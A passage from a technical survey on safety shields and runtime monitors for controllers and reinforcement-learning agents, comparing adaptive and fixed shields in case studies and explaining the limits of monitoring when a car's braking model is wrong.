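| Train, irregular tracks and low noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train, regular tracks and high noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Plane avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash, and the adaptive one recovered much of the reward that the fixed one gave up. In the river task, the robot doesn't know where the bridge is and can observe it only from nearby with its lamp on. The adaptive shield loosened its restrictions once the robot found the bridge, and the robot learned to walk to the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank to the bridge. The fixed shield kept the same restrictions even after the robot found the bridge, so the robot never learned to cross.

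The absence of crashes is consistent with the theorem, but simulated tasks cannot show that a real train would meet the compatibility conditions. The method also requires expert work. The four case studies produced 32 statements to prove. The prover handled 27 of them with little or no help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

### What monitoring cannot establish

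On the wet road, even a monitor with perfect sensors detects the error too late. Like the error estimator described earlier, it gets no data about the brakes while the car coasts, and the filter doesn't brake until the car is 25 m from the wall. After 0.1 s of braking, the speed is 19.4 m/s instead of the predicted 19.2 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm. By then the car is 23.03 m from the wall and needs 31.4 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 10 m/s.

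A 0.1 s test of the brakes at 40 m would have revealed the error in time, leaving 38 m to stop in. This is the same remedy as the deliberate braking used to collect data for a Gaussian process. But the test measures the brakes only where the car uses them, so the monitor could not detect a patch of ice 20 m from the wall until the car reached it.

Some errors never produce a mismatch between the model's predictions and the sensor readings. If the distance sensor always reads 2 m too long, the readings before and after each step are wrong by the same amount, so every transition fits the model while the car drives too close to the wall. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns of a related problem, in which the filter and the planner fail together because they use the same corrupted camera stream or map.

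That survey also points out that the filter needs a backup to switch to as well as an alarm. The designer has usually proved the backup safe with the same model that has just turned out to be wrong. Mitsch and Platzer guarantee a safe fallback only if the real dynamics stay within a known distance of the model. Without such a bound, they offer "best-effort mitigation".

With a known bound, the car can stop safely after an alarm if it keeps the distance that a robust filter requires, but the robust filter can ensure a safe stop without a monitor. The monitor adds a warning when the bound itself fails, for example when the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² on ice.

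A filter can also repair its model after an alarm. The method in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) detects violated assumptions about the environment, rewrites the specification and computes a new shield. But the current state may already be unsafe under the corrected model. The corrected model may also allow no shield, as with the hot-water tank, and it can still be wrong about behavior that has not yet occurred. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) therefore offers provable safety with adaptive models only where their accuracy is formally guaranteed.
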